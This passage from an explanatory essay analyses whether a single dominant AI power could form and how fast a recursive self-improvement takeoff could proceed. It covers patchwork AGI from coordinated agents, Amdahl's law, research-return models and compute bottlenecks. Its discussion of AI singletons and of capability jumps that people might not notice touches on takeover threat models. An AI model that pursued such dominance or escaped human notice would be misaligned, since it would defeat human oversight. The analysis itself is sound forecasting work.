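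Stone concludes that a government capable of preventing such disasters would have to spread ahead of the settlers or with them, observe every dangerous activity, and be impossible to overthrow. To cope with delay, he suggests superintelligences that act independently but coordinate with one another. This arrangement would amount to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. It would also undermine the assumption that each system's risk is independent, because agents with the same design might all be safe or all fail in the same way.

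Between galaxies, even occasional messages may be impossible. Olson (2022) calculates in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that if a civilisation spreads faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies will never be able to signal its home galaxy, because the universe's expansion will keep the signals from arriving. No central government could hold such a civilisation together, but its most distant regions could not attack the home galaxy either, since a fleet is slower than light. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe if they are out of causal contact, so the home galaxy could still have one.

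### General intelligence from many agents

A dominant power might begin as many agents rather than a single mind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. The agents would divide up tasks such as financial analysis, as the teams that Kim and colleagues tested did. A coordinating agent would assign the work and combine the results. With enough different specialists, such a network might be able to do any task that people routinely do.

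Tomašev and colleagues base their argument partly on economics. A leading general model costs too much for most routine tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialists. Common protocols then let these specialists find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues also think that AI agents can coordinate better than people, partly for the reasons Patel gives for his firm of copies. But this advantage is not automatic, since many teams of language models perform poorly.

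Delay is a small obstacle to this route. An agent that spends ten minutes reading company filings loses little by waiting 0.2 seconds for its instructions, and the network doesn't need shared state to be useful. The quality of coordination may matter far more. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which better routing, better protocols or less noisy communication can suddenly produce system-wide coordination without any individual agent improving. Tests of individual agents would miss the change. The model shows how such a jump could happen but not how likely it is.

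Tomašev and colleagues likewise think that a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator, and that people might not recognise it at first. They propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of data.

Such a network could lead to one dominant power or to many. If most agents depended on one coordinator, the coordinator's owner could decide which agents received work and might gain much of the control that a singleton needs. But Tomašev and colleagues also consider networks with no central coordinator, in which agents buy skills from one another or share them directly. Such a network would resemble Takahashi's ecosystem scenario. It might be far more capable than any person or company and still have no authority that could stop two members from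 starting an arms race.

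## What the limits imply for the speed of takeoff

A leading agent is more likely to make its lead permanent if AI improves quickly once machines do most of the research. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's equation for the pace:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's terms, optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Beyond the point he calls the crossover, most of the optimisation power comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the power available for the next. He thinks the rise to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thought could not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon limit it.

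### Three brakes on research

AI systems that do AI research have to wait for messages from other machines, for earlier steps that later ones depend on, and for experiments that need time and scarce computing power. These waits differ enormously in length. The table compares some typical times with the microsecond that Erdil allows for one hop between chips. The experiments of an hour and two weeks are illustrations, while the figure for training runs comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

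| Event | Duration | One-microsecond hops that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from the far side of the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 200,000 |
| Short experiment | 1 hour | 3.6 billion |
| Longer experiment | 2 weeks | 1.2 trillion |
| Training run for a leading model | 3 months or more | about 8 trillion |

Suppose a team of AI researchers spread around the world exchanges 1,000 messages, one after another, to plan a day-long experiment. Waiting for the replies adds 200 seconds, or about 0.2%. If the whole team runs in one data centre and a reply takes 10 microseconds, the wait falls to a hundredth of a second. The chips in a training run also wait for one another, which is part of why a run takes months, but the run's length already includes that delay.

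Message delay therefore slows research only slightly today, and would slow it greatly only if experiments became far shorter. If experiments lasted one second, the scattered team would spend 200 times as long exchanging messages as experimenting, and would do better to move into one building.

### Amdahl's law applied to research

Steps that have to follow one another are a more serious brake. Amdahl's formula also applies when AI speeds up part of the work instead of dividing it among processors. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes

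1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6 times faster

For example, a ten-week project might consist of eight weeks of reading, programming and analysis and two weeks of waiting for an experiment. If AI cut the eight weeks to 0.8 weeks, the project would still take 2.8 weeks. Even if AI did its share instantly, the experiment would take two weeks, so the project could be at most five times faster.

The same arithmetic explains why most tools that help their own makers don't set off an explosion. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes noticeable only when the tool helps with most of the work.

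*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the serial fraction. It borrows the software engineer Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental complexity, which comes from clumsy tools, and essential complexity, which belongs to the problem itself. On this view, AI removes only the accidental part. The paper supports this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that machines could profitably take over 4.6% of tasks. If machines did those tasks instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go less than 5% faster. But an estimate from 2024 is a poor guide to AI research, where AI already writes most of the code at some companies.

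People who expect a fast takeoff reply that the remaining 20% isn't fixed. AI might learn to do it too, or researchers might reorganise their work so that they need less of it. The overall gain then depends heavily on how much is left:

| Share AI speeds up | Overall, if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall, if it goes 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
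| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Under Amdahl's law, most of the possible gain from very fast AI comes at the end, when the last few tasks that AI can't speed up are eliminated. This slows the early part of a takeoff, but research could still accelerate very suddenly after years of speeding up only modestly.

The reply works best for tasks that consist of thinking, such as choosing which experiment to run. It works less well for long training runs, because a faster thinker still has to wait for them. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month run that can't start until the last one ends, there can be at most four generations a year. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers can get round this by improving the same model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient so that a model needs less of it to reach a given level. They admit that nobody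 knows how far either method can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

A takeoff lasting minutes or days would therefore need large improvements that don't depend on a new full-length training run. Over months or years, full-length runs could be enough, especially if each generation were a bigger step than the last.

### More researchers or faster ones

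Extra copies of an AI researcher help less than extra speed does. Economists usually describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent β describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out, and λ describes the penalty for working in parallel.

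If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, so λ is probably lower. If it is 0.5, 100 times as many copies make progress only 10 times as fast, because 100^0.5 is 10.

Suppose instead that the number of researchers stays the same but each thinks 100 times faster. They do a year's work in less than four days, and each can still build on what the others have found. Their progress could be up to 100 times as fast if nothing else slowed them down. In practice it would be slower than that, because their experiments would not automatically run 100 times faster.

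Distributed-computing limits affect takeoff most here. For the reasons Cannell and Erdil gave, extra chips mostly allow a developer to run more copies of a mind, not a faster one, and the parallel penalty applies to copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands, and with λ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 32 times faster.

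The model also gives a condition for research to keep accelerating. Once AI does all the research, more efficient algorithms allow more copies to run on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate, Ȧ/A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research effort, or r. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1 and gradually falls if r is below 1.

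The parallel penalty affects how quickly growth accelerates even when r stays the same. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms alone, without more chips. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

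### A ceiling on working in parallel

Jones's model assumes that the penalty stays the same however many researchers there are, so a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, thinks this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

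He adds a quantity called parallelisation technology, which covers whatever helps researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Useful research effort then equals the number of researchers available or the number this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

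Three outcomes are possible once AI does the research, depending on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the earlier models still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still happen, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

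Trammell's extreme case shows why more chips alone can't remove the need to run experiments in sequence. Testing every possible model at once would avoid the sequence, but a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

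He also gives reasons why the ceiling might be high. New copies need no training before they join a project, and they can share code and results directly. AI researchers might also become much smarter, and the parallel penalty does not apply to that gain. Today's copies tend to think alike, which is a serious weakness in a research team, but developers might learn to make them more varied than people.

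Trammell's argument is sound but incomplete, because nobody has measured how fast the limit on useful agents rises. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and finding the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Studies of agent teams already find such a point at fewer than ten agents in some cases, but they used particular models and tools, and the speed of takeoff depends on how fast better tools raise the limit.

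### Whether thought can replace computing power

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models, while 90% went to experiments. If millions of AI researchers had to share the same chips, most might have to wait their turn.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

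Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. The weight α determines how much each input counts, and Forethought sets it at a half. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and computing power stays fixed, more thinking can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. In the table, today's pace is set to 1.

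| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | none |

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a figure of about −0.4 for American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could make software improve only about six times as fast as today, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

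Forethought replies that AI research differs from manufacturing. The economic studies compare workplaces with at most about twice as many workers per machine, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. The studies also count only extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. In one survey, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that making every researcher as good as a company's best would speed up progress sixfold. Over longer periods, people find new ways of working that make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and fast AIs might do this in days or weeks.

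The most important reply is that research needs experiments, not computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. But Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Algorithms kept improving even though the world could run fewer experiments at that scale than ten years earlier.

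This history is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on near-frontier experiments alone. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff on fixed hardware, because total computing power grew enormously over the same ten years, which let researchers run many more small experiments.

Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of computing power would probably not stop an explosion until its late stages. The table suggests that the shortage would matter somewhat earlier, since with 1,000 times as much thinking, progress is three times slower at a ρ of −0.2 than at 0. Still, Forethought's overall estimate is a cautious 10–40% chance that developers could get the effect of 100,000 times as much training computing power within a year without new hardware.

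Direct studies of AI companies have not settled whether limited compute would prevent a software explosion. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) used changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips to estimate how far one can replace the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

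The answer also affects the estimates of r. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and applies if only research effort matters. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of that effort and stays fixed, adding researchers brings only about a third of the return. That would put r at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and progress would slow down instead of accelerating, so a single uncertain assumption about experiments can reverse the forecast.

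### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained from abler AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they take the return to research as 1. They estimate from past models that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

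The best available figures fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programming. In a later survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

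Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and human labour is only one part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, as in one estimate they cite, quadrupling its productivity raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

The calculation depends on several rough numbers, and the most important one is the hardest to measure. The calculation also gives an average over the period, although the gain from each point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they can't rule out that it will be in the near future. Chan and colleagues go slightly further, interpreting the same line of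 work to mean that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This is another form of Amdahl's law. As A₂ grows, the overall figure levels off at A₁ unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become only twice as efficient. If better algorithms help mainly in very large models, as some evidence suggests, progress will eventually stall without more computing power for training.

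An acceleration could also be limited to fields where AI can check results quickly. AI can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, but finding out whether a drug works takes much longer. AI might therefore improve very rapidly at programming and mathematics while its progress in medicine or business remained slow.

### Code, releases and research

Recent figures from AI companies show that AI's contribution to coding has grown much more than research has sped up. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in a September 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic said it had found no sustained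 twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

Amdahl's law can reconcile these figures. Suppose programming took half of research time, and AI made programming eight times faster. Research as a whole would then go 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8 times, faster. The absence of a twofold acceleration in research is therefore compatible with a large gain in programming speed, although it doesn't prove there was one.

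Software developers elsewhere show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Making coding alone 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30% if coding took about 36% of the time needed for each release. The rest of the time might go on deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and waiting for other people. If coding did take 36% of the time, even instant coding would raise releases by no more than about 56%.

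Other explanations fit the same numbers:

- People may use cheap code for things that weren't worth writing before, such as one-off scripts and extra tests.
- AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that someone later has to repair.
- Each release may contain more than it used to, so counting releases misses some of the gain.
- Developers may need time to reorganise their work, as factories did when they adopted electric motors.
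- Users may not want more software. Downloads did not rise in step with releases, which points this way.

Better data could separate these explanations. If the bottleneck is serial, finished code should wait longer for review or experiments. If much of the new code has little value, we would expect developers to delete or replace more of it soon after writing it. A shortage of reviewers would look like a serial bottleneck at first, but companies could relieve it by hiring more people or trusting AI to review code.

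Self-reported gains are larger than those in the system card. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR estimated their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while the estimate in the earlier survey at Anthropic was four times. These estimates may be too high because people tend to judge by the tasks AI helps them with most. A person who finishes a program in a quarter of the time may then spend the afternoon waiting for a result.

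AI is also beginning to take over work beyond programming. Anthropic compared research decisions made by Claude with those made by people. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Claude completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

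Even if Claude did that 26% of the work instantly, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, provided nothing else changed. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. Amdahl's law therefore predicts modest acceleration in 2026, whether or not AI can eventually do the remaining work.
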